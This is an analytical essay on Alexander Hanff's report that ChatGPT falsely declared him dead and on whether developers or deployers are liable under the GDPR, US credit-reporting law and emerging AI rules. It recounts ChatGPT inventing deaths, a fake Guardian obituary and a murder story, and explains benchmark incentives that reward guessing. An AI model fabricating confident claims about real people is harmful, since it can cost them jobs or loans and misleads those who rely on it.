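# Alexander Hanff on holding AI developers liable for harm from false outputs

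## What did ChatGPT say about Alexander Hanff, and what did Hanff conclude?

Alexander Hanff is a privacy technologist who works on European data protection law. In early 2023, Hanff asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, who Alexander Hanff was. The reply summarised Hanff's career and then falsely stated that Hanff had died. In an essay for The Register, a technology news site, Hanff described the exchange, warned that such inventions could lead to people losing jobs or being refused loans, and called for ChatGPT to be destroyed. The law has not yet settled whether a company is liable when its language model states something false about a person and harm follows.

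Hanff came to the subject as a privacy specialist. According to *Alexander Hanff, CIPP/E, CIPT, FIP*, a biography from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy workers, Hanff began as a computer scientist with a background in psychology, moved into policy work in 2008 and spent three years at the campaign group Privacy International. The biography also says Hanff was directly involved in developing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that governs the use of information about identifiable people. In *About Alexander Hanff*, Hanff also lists an advanced master of laws in privacy and data protection.

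A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. The developer is the company that builds a model and offers it to others, here OpenAI, while a deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own work, such as a recruiter or a bank. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or otherwise put it right. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was careless. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) points out that AI systems are not legal persons, so a model cannot be a defendant and claimants have to bring claims against developers, operators or deployers.

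### The exchange

Hanff began the conversation by asking ChatGPT who Alexander Hanff was, so no earlier messages could have steered the answer. Most of the answer accurately summarized Hanff's career, but it also claimed that Hanff had died in 2019. Later in the conversation, ChatGPT named newspapers that had supposedly covered the death and gave a link to an obituary in the Guardian. Both the obituary and the link were made up.

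Several other people then asked ChatGPT about Hanff and got similar answers. This suggests that the model was likely to end a biography of Hanff with his death, and that the first answer was not a one-off accident.

ChatGPT has also described other living people as dead. Polanco, in *WTF?! ChatGPT says that I'm dead*, describes a reply that mixed correct details of a journalist's career with a death on September 13, 2021, at the age of 38. Polanco was 41 on that date. When asked for the cause of death, ChatGPT answered that nobody had disclosed it. A columnist in the British magazine Prospect asked friends to request their own biographies, and some received glowing accounts that ended in an untimely death. The columnist's explanation is that many online biographies are obituaries, so a text that imitates a biography will sometimes end like an obituary.

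The column reports no test of this conjecture, but it fits the other errors the friends found. ChatGPT said that nearly everyone had a spouse and two children, including people who were single, and that several computer scientists had won Nobel prizes, although there is no Nobel prize in computer science. Published biographies tend to contain such details. The column similarly says that ChatGPT adds footnotes to academic prose because academic prose has them, and that the papers they cite may not exist. The Guardian link looks like the same error, since a report of a death usually comes with a newspaper's name and a request for a source usually gets a web address in reply.

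### Why a model guesses

Hanff describes the false answers as lies and raises self-preservation as a possible motive. Both descriptions assume too much. A liar believes a statement is false and wants someone else to believe it. Self-preservation would require ChatGPT to have a stake in avoiding exposure, and a fabricated link is poor evidence of that because a much more ordinary process would produce the same link.

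*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes that process. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper's explanation begins with pretraining, when a model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out if the training text mentions it once or never. Yet that text contains thousands of sentences in which a date follows "was born on". When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

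The paper turns this into a lower bound on errors. Imagine using the model as a judge of whether statements are true: it counts a statement as valid if it assigns that statement more than a certain probability. Test the judge on a set that is half true statements and half random false ones. For a model fresh from pretraining, Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that could plausibly appear. For birthdays, the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny, since every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of real text at the chosen cut-off, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero.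 When both terms are small, a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will, roughly, generate false ones at about twice the rate at which it misjudges test statements.

For facts without a pattern, the error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The paper's example of a fact that might appear only once is a birthday in an obituary.

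The theorem concerns error rates over a whole class of facts, so it cannot explain why ChatGPT gave one particular answer about Hanff. It does make false details about a moderately well-known person unsurprising, especially alongside a career summary that drew on better-documented material. It does not explain why the false detail was a death, and the obituary conjecture is still the best candidate explanation for that.

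Dismissing ChatGPT as autocomplete goes too far the other way. Fortune (2024) came close to this when it wrote that chatbots predict likely words and "have no concept of truth". Kalai and colleagues are more careful. Their proof does not depend on next-word prediction, and they cite research in which a model's internal activations carried signals about whether its answer was accurate. A model may therefore have some usable information about its own uncertainty and still give a confident answer. That is not yet lying, but it raises the question of why the developer's later training fails to make better use of the signal.

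The paper's answer concerns how models are graded. After pretraining, developers tune their models and compare them on standard tests, most of which award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none, so guessing always gives a better expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and deducting points for mistakes. With a threshold of 90%, a model would lose nine points for a wrong answer, so it would do better to abstain unless it was more than 90% sure.

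OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, shows how much choice developers have over how often a model gives false answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The newer model was correct nearly as often as the older one (22% versus 24%) and gave about a third as many false answers, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

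In the same piece, OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT still hallucinates but rejected the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. The work has since appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Its explanation is convenient for a developer because it puts much of the blame on benchmarks used across the field. But developers decide how far to pursue high scores on those benchmarks. This supports Hanff's complaint better than talk of lying does, because OpenAI's choices could have made a false obituary more likely without anyone there intending one.

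### Hanff's argument

Hanff's first objection is that the model should not have held the data. Information about a living person is personal data, European law restricts what companies may do with it, and Hanff saw no sign that OpenAI had respected those limits. Whether or not the objection is right in law, it only partly explains the false claim that he had died, because the model generated that claim rather than repeating a stored record that OpenAI should have deleted. Removing Hanff's name from the training text might have left the model with less information and led it to make up more, unless it had also learned to decline the question. The objection applies better to the accurate part of the answer, which must have drawn on existing information about him.

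Hanff reproduces a list of ethical frameworks that supposedly governed ChatGPT's training and argues that either OpenAI never applied them or they do not work. Hanff got the list second-hand, which weakens the argument considerably, because OpenAI may never have adopted these frameworks and so can't be said to have failed them. Even if the list is accurate, there is a possibility between these two, since a developer can sincerely endorse a principle such as avoiding harm and then train its model on an objective that doesn't include it. If Kalai and colleagues are right, something like this happened across the industry, with companies saying they valued honesty about uncertainty while competing on tests that penalized it.

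Hanff's third claim is that people will take what ChatGPT produces as true and use it in decisions about other people, such as who gets a job interview or a mortgage. This claim matters most to the question of responsibility, because a false death notice does its damage when somebody acts on it. The claim does not depend on any theory of what goes on inside the model.

Hanff concludes that ChatGPT should be destroyed. This would protect people in the future, but it would not compensate someone who had already lost a loan. Holding OpenAI liable would compensate that person, though ChatGPT might keep running. Hanff does not say which legal duty OpenAI breached towards a person harmed in this way, whether that person would have to prove carelessness, or how to split blame between OpenAI and a bank that relied on the answer.

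Hanff does not seem to have filled the gap later. The list of posts on Hanff's blog in late November 2026, shown beside *GTA 6, player profiling and the law*, covers cookie banners, browser tracking, spyware and data sovereignty, but not liability for false outputs or the warnings that developers attach to them. Hanff (2026), an October post on the social network Mastodon, is again about consent, this time for websites that use Chrome's AI features to track visitors. Hanff may have said more in a 2023 interview, but none has come to light. The case for developer liability is therefore reconstructed from the facts and worries in Hanff's essay and from other people's legal reasoning.

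### The corrections and the letter

After Hanff made the exchange public, some users told ChatGPT that he was alive. The false reports stopped, and Hanff believed the corrections were the reason. This is doubtful, because a correction typed into a chat affects the rest of that chat, not the model other people use. A developer may, however, use conversations to train a later version.

OpenAI's reported position also counts against Hanff's belief. Fortune describes a complaint that the privacy group noyb filed on behalf of its founder, Max Schrems, who had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a false date of birth for him. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied that this was impossible. If OpenAI could not correct a date on request, it is unlikely that a few users' chats corrected ChatGPT's false claim that Hanff was dead.

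A false report can disappear for other reasons. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, as Kalai's three birthdays show, and OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime. OpenAI can also block a name. Willison (2024) noted that the ChatGPT app stopped with an error instead of printing certain names, many of which belonged to people who had complained of defamation. The block did not affect the version of the model that OpenAI offers to programmers, which suggests that OpenAI had added a filter on top of the model rather than changed what the model had learned. Hanff's name was not among those Willison listed, so it is unknown why the reports stopped.

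Hanff also sent OpenAI a formal letter asking it to account for what had happened. OpenAI had not replied when the essay appeared, and no later reply has surfaced. OpenAI's answer to another person gives some idea of what a reply might have contained. *My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI* (Breunig, 2023) reproduces a message of April 7, 2023, in which OpenAI's support staff said they had searched the training data for Breunig's "verified personal data, such as email address" and found nothing. Hanff would have learned very little from such a search, because a model can learn about a person from articles that contain no email address, and a search of the training data will not find an obituary that the model made up.

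Hanff did eventually threaten an AI developer with legal action, but over consent to changes on a user's computer rather than false outputs. In April 2026 Hanff reported that Anthropic's Claude Desktop application silently placed files in the folders of several web browsers, including browsers that the user had not installed. The files allow approved browser extensions to start a program outside the browser's protective sandbox. When Anthropic did not respond, Hanff published a cease-and-desist notice citing a provision of Malta's criminal code and Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device. The notice gave Anthropic 72 hours to issue an update that removed the files, or Hanff would file criminal and civil complaints. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) called the word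 "spyware" unfair but agreed that the files gave attackers more to target and that Anthropic should have told users. Malwarebytes had asked Anthropic for comment and had added no reply by late August. Hanff's blog reported no outcome as of early December, and Hanff's *Using Claude to reclaim privacy by replacing mobile apps* shows that Hanff still uses the company's products. The notice names the law, the alleged violation and the remedy, while the 2023 essay does none of this for a person whom ChatGPT has declared dead.

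<!-- Note for the editor: S4, the copy of The Register's essay, is not used. The researcher's tool had marked the essay's page as not to be used and not to be sought elsewhere, and the question of whether this copy may be used is still open. What the section says about the essay comes from your brief. If you clear S4, its details can be added. -->

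## How could an invented fact cost someone a job or a loan, and who would answer for it?

A false report of a death does little damage while it stays in a chat window. Hanff imagined two cases in which it could do more. In one, a recruiter with 11,000 applications asks a language model to remove applicants who are not real people. In the other, a bank uses a model to check a borrower's identity and screen for money laundering.

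### The recruiter's 11,000 applications

The recruiter first chooses to have a model sort the applications and writes the prompt. The model uses the CV and whatever it learned about the applicant's name in training, with no register of living people to check against. If it falsely states that the applicant is dead, as ChatGPT did with Hanff, the recruiter's software discards the application, and the applicant gets a standard rejection or no reply.

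The developer could have prevented the error by training the model to decline when it is unsure. The recruiter could have caught it even more easily by emailing the rejected applicants and seeing who replied. The applicant, who could have corrected it in a minute, never saw the model's answer.

Suppose the model falsely reports one applicant in 1,000 as dead, so the recruiter discards 11 of the 11,000. If there is one vacancy and every applicant has an equal chance, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the recruiter has discarded the person it would have hired. The recruiter therefore loses almost nothing and has little reason to look for the error. Each of the 11 would also struggle to prove a loss, because they lost only a small chance of a job.

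That changes when many firms use the same model. Suppose the same 11,000 people apply to ten firms. If the firms use unrelated models that err independently, they make about 110 false rejections, spread over nearly 110 people, and almost everyone affected still has nine live applications. If they share one model that repeats its mistakes exactly, the total is still 110, but all ten firms wrongly reject the same 11 people.

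Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested a version of this in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They found that when decision-makers trained their systems on the same data, the same people were more likely to get bad outcomes from all of them. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, because the results depended largely on how each user adapted it. Two recruiters who word their requests differently might therefore get different answers about the same applicant, and the hypothetical in which the error repeats every time is the worst case. Still, several people who separately asked ChatGPT about Hanff got similar answers.

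### The bank's checks

One false answer from an AI can lose a mortgage applicant the loan, since the applicant is not competing with 11,000 others. It could also lead to a fraud inquiry, which is worse than a refusal. Criminals apply for credit in the names of dead people, so a bank that believes its applicant is dead has grounds to suspect identity theft.

The bank can easily catch the mistake by asking for a passport or checking an official record of deaths. The applicant is worse off than the jobseeker in one respect, because money-laundering laws commonly forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them as suspicious. The bank may therefore be unable to tell the applicant what needs correcting.

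### Were such uses already here?

Hanff claimed that uses like these had arrived or soon would. His claim has held up well for hiring in general. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026) reports that more than 95% of US employers run background checks before hiring, and that a growing proportion use automated systems to process the results. Eightfold AI sells software for ranking candidates, and its customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Unlawfully Collects Job Applicants’ Data*, a summary of a case against the company, reports the claim that Eightfold uses proprietary technology to turn applicants' personal information into profiles and rankings for employers.

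The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging AI Legal Risks* (2026) describes an older suit against the pharmacy chain CVS over video-interview software advertised as helping with "lie detection" and "screening out embellishers". This is the closest example to a filter for fake applicants, although the software was marketed to assess whether applicants were honest, not whether they existed. The case does show that employers will buy software to decide whom to believe.

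There is much less evidence for the specific uses. No recruiter is publicly known to have asked a general chatbot which applicants exist, and the best-documented credit cases involve statistical scores rather than language models. No refusal of a job or loan is publicly known to have rested on a fact that a language model invented.

The known disputes concern other kinds of error. Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them, which illustrates how one supplier can affect a person's access to a large part of the job market. A background check can also confuse an applicant with a dead or convicted namesake, but that record is real and belongs to somebody else. An invented fact has no record behind it, so the applicant has no source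 to correct.

Lawyers have been looking for cases, so the absence of any is some evidence that people aren't being denied jobs or loans this way. The evidence is weak, though, because someone rejected over an invented fact would have no reason to suspect it.

### What European law gives the applicant

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention. These are nearly the same as Hanff's two scenarios.

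Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that contains safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

The recruiter might well qualify for the contract exception. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to produce a shortlist. The recruiter would still have to give a rejected applicant a human review on request.

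It is harder to say whether the duty extends beyond the recruiter or the bank to the company whose system produced the answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had calculated her score, it described its methods in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets, and pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions.

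The Court rejected that division of labour. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. The German court had found that banks refused applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on the ruling, points out that a bank employee had made the final decision, so human involvement at that stage does not necessarily relieve the supplier of responsibility. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the data protection lawyer Boardman reads the ruling as placing the duties on the credit agency as well as the lender.

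The Court's practical concern was that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the lender could not supply one because it generally does not have the information.

OpenAI is only partly comparable to SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated a particular score about a particular person and sold it for use in lending. OpenAI supplies a general tool, while the recruiter provides the CV, asks the question and decides what to do with the answer. The ruling also concerns only credit scores. A company that sells candidate rankings is much more like SCHUFA than the developer of the underlying model is. The argument for extending the ruling to developers of general tools is that people would otherwise face the same gap in protection, but no court seems to have tested it.

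In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could require an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A formula alone was not enough, and the system's complexity did not excuse the lack of a clear explanation. One acceptable method could be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

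That method would work very well on an invented death, because someone told "You would have passed if our system had recorded you as alive" would see the mistake at once. They could also find it by using their separate right to see their personal data, which the Court linked to checking the data's accuracy. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

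An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told the customer enough. What the company had told her even suggested that her credit was good. It gave her nothing further, the enforcement authority decided that the company had done its duty, and the dispute went to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. More than five years after she had won, the customer was still trying to enforce the judgment.

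The EU AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone is refused a job or a loan. It treats systems for selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness as high-risk, with requirements on accuracy and human oversight. Those duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments moved the date to December 2, 2027. They may also fall more heavily on the deployer than Hanff would like. Under Article 25, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the legal duties of that system's provider, so a recruiter who uses a chatbot to screen CVs could have the duties of both deployer and provider.

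### The Fair Credit Reporting Act and Eightfold

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closer to what Hanff's applicant needs. It regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and others. An employer that intends to reject someone because of such a report must first give that person a copy, and the person can dispute what it contains. An applicant whose report included a false obituary would therefore be able to see the error.

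The Act also requires reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to assure the maximum possible accuracy. This is closer to negligence than to strict liability, because an agency with reasonable procedures can make a mistake without breaking the rule. The sums can still be large. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a claim that a coding error at a credit agency altered people's scores for about three weeks in 2022. No language model was involved and a settlement is not a finding of fault, but the company that produced the faulty information is paying.

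The issue in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is whether the Act covers AI screening. Two jobseekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed the suit in a California state court on January 20, 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), they allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside their applications and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for each applicant's likelihood of success. In their complaint, *Kistler et al v Eightfold AI Inc*, they also allege that applicants have no meaningful chance to review or dispute this report before it affects the decision. Their claim does not depend on showing that the score was biased or even wrong.

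Eightfold moved the case to federal court in March and in April asked the court to dismiss it. The company argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company added in July that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports. No ruling on the motion had surfaced by early December.

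TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that the plaintiffs are stretching a decades-old law to cover developers and that legislators should decide the matter. The objection has some merit, because Congress had in mind companies that keep files on people, and a model that makes up a death has no file. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, also withdrew its 2024 guidance applying the Act to employers' use of outside data.

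But an invented fact also makes Eightfold's defence harder for other suppliers to use. A supplier can't plausibly say that it only analyses what applicants send in if its system reports a death that no applicant mentioned. Even so, a win for the plaintiffs would bind a company that sells hiring scores, and OpenAI could still argue that a general chatbot is different.

### Should the deployer pay?

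The obvious objection to Hanff's focus on the developer is that the recruiter or bank chose the tool, decided what to ask it and acted on the answer without checking. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is usually cited in support. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

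The decision is good support for holding deployers responsible for the tools they use, but it does little to support excusing developers, because no developer was a party and the tribunal had no need to consider one. It also came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts. Its reasoning fits Hanff's scenarios badly because Moffatt read the false statement and relied on it, whereas in those scenarios the bank relies on the statement and the person harmed never sees it.

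The applicant's side can reply that the deployer cannot inspect the model. A bank can run test questions, but it cannot see why the model produces an obituary for a particular name, and it cannot retrain the model to abstain. Even litigation may not reveal how a system works. In May 2026 the judge in Mobley's case refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data, because the company's lawyers had compiled it to give legal advice.

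This reply is weaker than it seems, because a deployer doesn't need to see inside a model to know that it should confirm a death before rejecting an application. If it fails to do so, the deployer is the right defendant, and the developer's secrecy is no defence. The developer should answer for the things that only it controls, such as how often the model guesses and what the developer tells customers about the errors it has measured.

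Some American law is moving towards such a split. In Mobley's case, the court let federal claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because its software took part in decisions rather than simply applying the employers' criteria. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law. Hanff's applicant could not simply copy these claims, because they allege discrimination and being mistaken for dead is not a protected characteristic. But they do establish that selling the tool rather than using it does not automatically protect a company from liability claims.

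New state laws specify in advance what developers and deployers must do. According to Quinn Emanuel, a Connecticut act in force since October 2026 requires developers of hiring tools to give deployers the information they need to comply, and requires deployers to notify applicants in writing before a decision. From January 2027, Colorado will require meaningful review of adverse automated decisions by a person with the power to overturn them. But the Colorado law does not count a summary of a candidate's profile prepared for a human reader as an automated decision, so it may not cover a recruiter who reads "deceased 2019" in a summary and moves on to the next candidate.

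Who finally pays may depend on contracts the applicant has never seen. A deployer that compensates an applicant would ordinarily try to recover some of the money from its supplier. National Law Review describes a "liability squeeze" in which courts hold suppliers more accountable while suppliers' contracts push the risk back to customers. If courts enforce those terms, the developer has less financial reason to reduce errors that only it can reduce. European liability rules may not fill this gap. Wachter (2024) argued in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* that the EU's framework, including the Product Liability Directive, neglects hallucinations and financial losses from faulty AI.

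Applicants can use these routes only if they know that a model was involved. Connecticut's notice would tell a jobseeker this, and the GDPR requires a company to disclose automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. A recruiter who informally pastes CVs into a chatbot is the least likely to send either notice and the most likely to get an answer that nobody has tested.

<!-- Note for the editor: S4, the copy of Hanff's essay, is again not used. It came back with this section's pages, but I have seen no answer to the question of whether it may be used, so both scenarios come from your brief alone, and Hanff's own evidence for the "already here or coming" claim is left out. The following are from general knowledge, not from the pages supplied, and need checking: Picking on the Same Person; Moffatt v. Air Canada; the AI Act's dates, high-risk duties and Article 25; the 2018 guidelines'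 recruitment example; the bank secrecy rule; the Fair Credit Reporting Act's pre-rejection copy; and the withdrawal of the consumer bureau's guidance in May 2025. Any amendment of Article 22 GDPR since the two rulings also needs checking. -->

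## Does European law make developers answer for false statements about people?

The GDPR gives a person in Hanff's position a fairly direct claim. It requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to ensure that the data is accurate. OpenAI is the controller for ChatGPT's answers to the public. Getting a ruling on such a claim has been difficult. The best-known complaints are still undecided, and a court has annulled the one fine that a European regulator imposed on OpenAI.

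### The accuracy principle and its remedies

Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, a controller must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It must also take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct without delay any data that are inaccurate given the purposes it uses them for. The principle does not require perfect accuracy, and lawyers disagree about which steps are reasonable for a system whose outputs are predictions.

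The GDPR protects only living people, so it gives Hanff several rights over ChatGPT's false statement that he was dead. Article 15 lets him ask OpenAI what data about him it processes and where the data came from. Article 16 entitles him to have false data corrected, and Article 17 to have data erased in certain cases, such as when the processing is unlawful, though freedom of expression can outweigh that right. Article 82 entitles him to compensation for financial loss and for non-material harm such as distress.

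The CJEU has held that a claimant under Article 82 of the GDPR must show a breach, actual damage and a causal link between them, though the damage need not be serious. The Court also held in 2023 that the controller must have been at fault, and that courts should presume fault unless the controller disproves it. That puts Article 82 somewhere between negligence and strict liability. The presumption helps an applicant who has no access to OpenAI's internal information, but the applicant must still prove that the model's answer led to the bank's refusal.

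The right of access has proved hard to use against a language model. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes someone who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for all the personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index of people. It could search for an identifier such as an email address, but that would not find everything about a person, and it had found no instance of the complainant's address. Breunig received much the same answer. The complainant had been dissatisfied with an earlier reply but sent the Commission no further objection after this explanation. The Commission treated the matter as settled nearly two years after the original request, which does not mean it found that OpenAI's answer satisfied Article 15.

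### The noyb complaints

noyb's complaint of April 2024, about Max Schrems's date of birth, was not quite the first. Fortune notes that the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik had complained to Poland's regulator the year before. OpenAI's defence in the Schrems case was more interesting than a plain refusal. According to Christakis (2024), in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*, OpenAI said it could suppress the wrong date only by blocking all information about Schrems, which would interfere with its freedom to inform and the public's right to know about a public figure.

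This argument has some merit, since a politician should not be able to disappear from ChatGPT by pointing to a wrong birthday. But the conflict arises only because OpenAI's filter could not remove just one fact, which is a reason to build a better filter and only weakly justifies leaving the date wrong.

The second complaint involved a much worse error about a private person. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. These details identified him as the subject of the answer, much as the accurate career summary identified Hanff.

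OpenAI sent Holmen a template reply. It later released a version of ChatGPT that searches the web when someone asks about a person, and the murder story stopped appearing. noyb still asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the false data may remain inside the system and that the GDPR covers internal data as well as published data.

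noyb also attacked OpenAI's disclaimer, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Its lawyers argue that a company cannot cancel a legal duty by announcing that it does not meet it. Christakis prefers to call such notices "explainers", because they teach users how the system works. A taskforce of European regulators took a position between these in May 2024. As Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reports, it found OpenAI's transparency measures useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

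The taskforce had the better view. A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes may be one reasonable step, but it reaches the recruiter. OpenAI owes the duty of accuracy to the applicant, who doesn't see the warning and still loses the job.

Neither complaint has produced a decision. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads on cross-border cases, and OpenAI's main establishment is in Dublin. noyb tried unsuccessfully to avoid this by naming OpenAI's American company and arguing that the Irish office mostly did sales. The Irish regulator had taken the lead in Holmen's case by June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026. The Austrian regulator concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the birth-date case alone. That case reached a complaints unit in Dublin in January 2025 and had gone no further by December of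 that year, according to noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

The same rule undid Italy's fine. The Italian regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but Ireland had become the lead authority in February 2024. On March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the decision because Italy no longer had the power to make it, PPC Land (2026) reports. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the wider record in its subtitle as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". The violations alleged against OpenAI concerned the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks and an unreported data breach, so upholding the fine would have settled little about false statements.

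When ChatGPT generated the claim that Hanff was dead, OpenAI had no European establishment, and any national regulator could have taken up a complaint from its own residents. Under the Rome court's reasoning, that regulator would have had to finish the case by February 2024 or send it to the Irish regulator. Someone who does not want to wait for the Irish regulator can sue the controller under the GDPR in their own country's courts, but at their own expense.

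### Is an invented death personal data?

Some critics think the complaints should fail no matter who decides them. Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* compares ChatGPT to a friend who makes up somebody's birthday. Nobody would order the friend to correct a record that doesn't exist. On this view, the GDPR's rights make sense only for a system that stores and retrieves facts.

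Readers quoted the regulation in replies beneath the article. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and processing includes using or disclosing that data, with storage as just one example. The readers are right about the wording. The right to correction would also be useless if a statement stopped being personal data because it was false. The friend's case is different because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities, and OpenAI runs a business. Techdirt accepted that a complaint would fit a chatbot that retrieves information from a database. ChatGPT now searches the web for people's names, so that exception covers far more of its answers than it did in 2024.

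In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen proposes that an invented statement counts as personal data only if it appears factual rather than fictional. A biography that gives 2019 as the year of Hanff's death and links to a Guardian obituary would be personal data because it looks like fact, while a detective story in which he dies would not.

Whether a language model itself contains personal data is also disputed. Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in July 2024 that it does not. In its view, training breaks text into fragments and turns them into numbers that capture general patterns, and the model generates each answer rather than looking it up. People could therefore exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model. Critics answered, in Christakis's phrase, "If it comes out, it must be in there". Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*,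 likens the model's parameters to encrypted information and the prompt to the key. If an ordinary user can use that key, Hacker argues, the parameters are personal data too. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, called for models to be assessed case by case.

Hacker's comparison works well for a memorised phone number but less well for an invented death, because there was no original record of the death to encrypt. Still, several people got similar answers about Hanff, so something in the model must have made a death likely. For someone in his position, the dispute mainly affects the remedy. Both camps accept that the GDPR covers the output. If it also covers the model, a regulator could demand that the developer change or even delete the model. Otherwise, suppressing the false sentence may be enough.

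The United Kingdom's regulator, which applies its own version of the GDPR, proposed in April 2024 that the required accuracy of an output should depend on the tool's purpose. Under this proposal, a tool that invents storylines for games need not be accurate about real people, while one that summarises customer complaints must be. Christakis agrees, and warns that a stricter rule would obstruct harmless uses such as brainstorming. But a general chatbot has no single purpose. The same model can be used to write a storyline and to answer a bank's question, and a developer could describe the whole product as creative to lower the standard.

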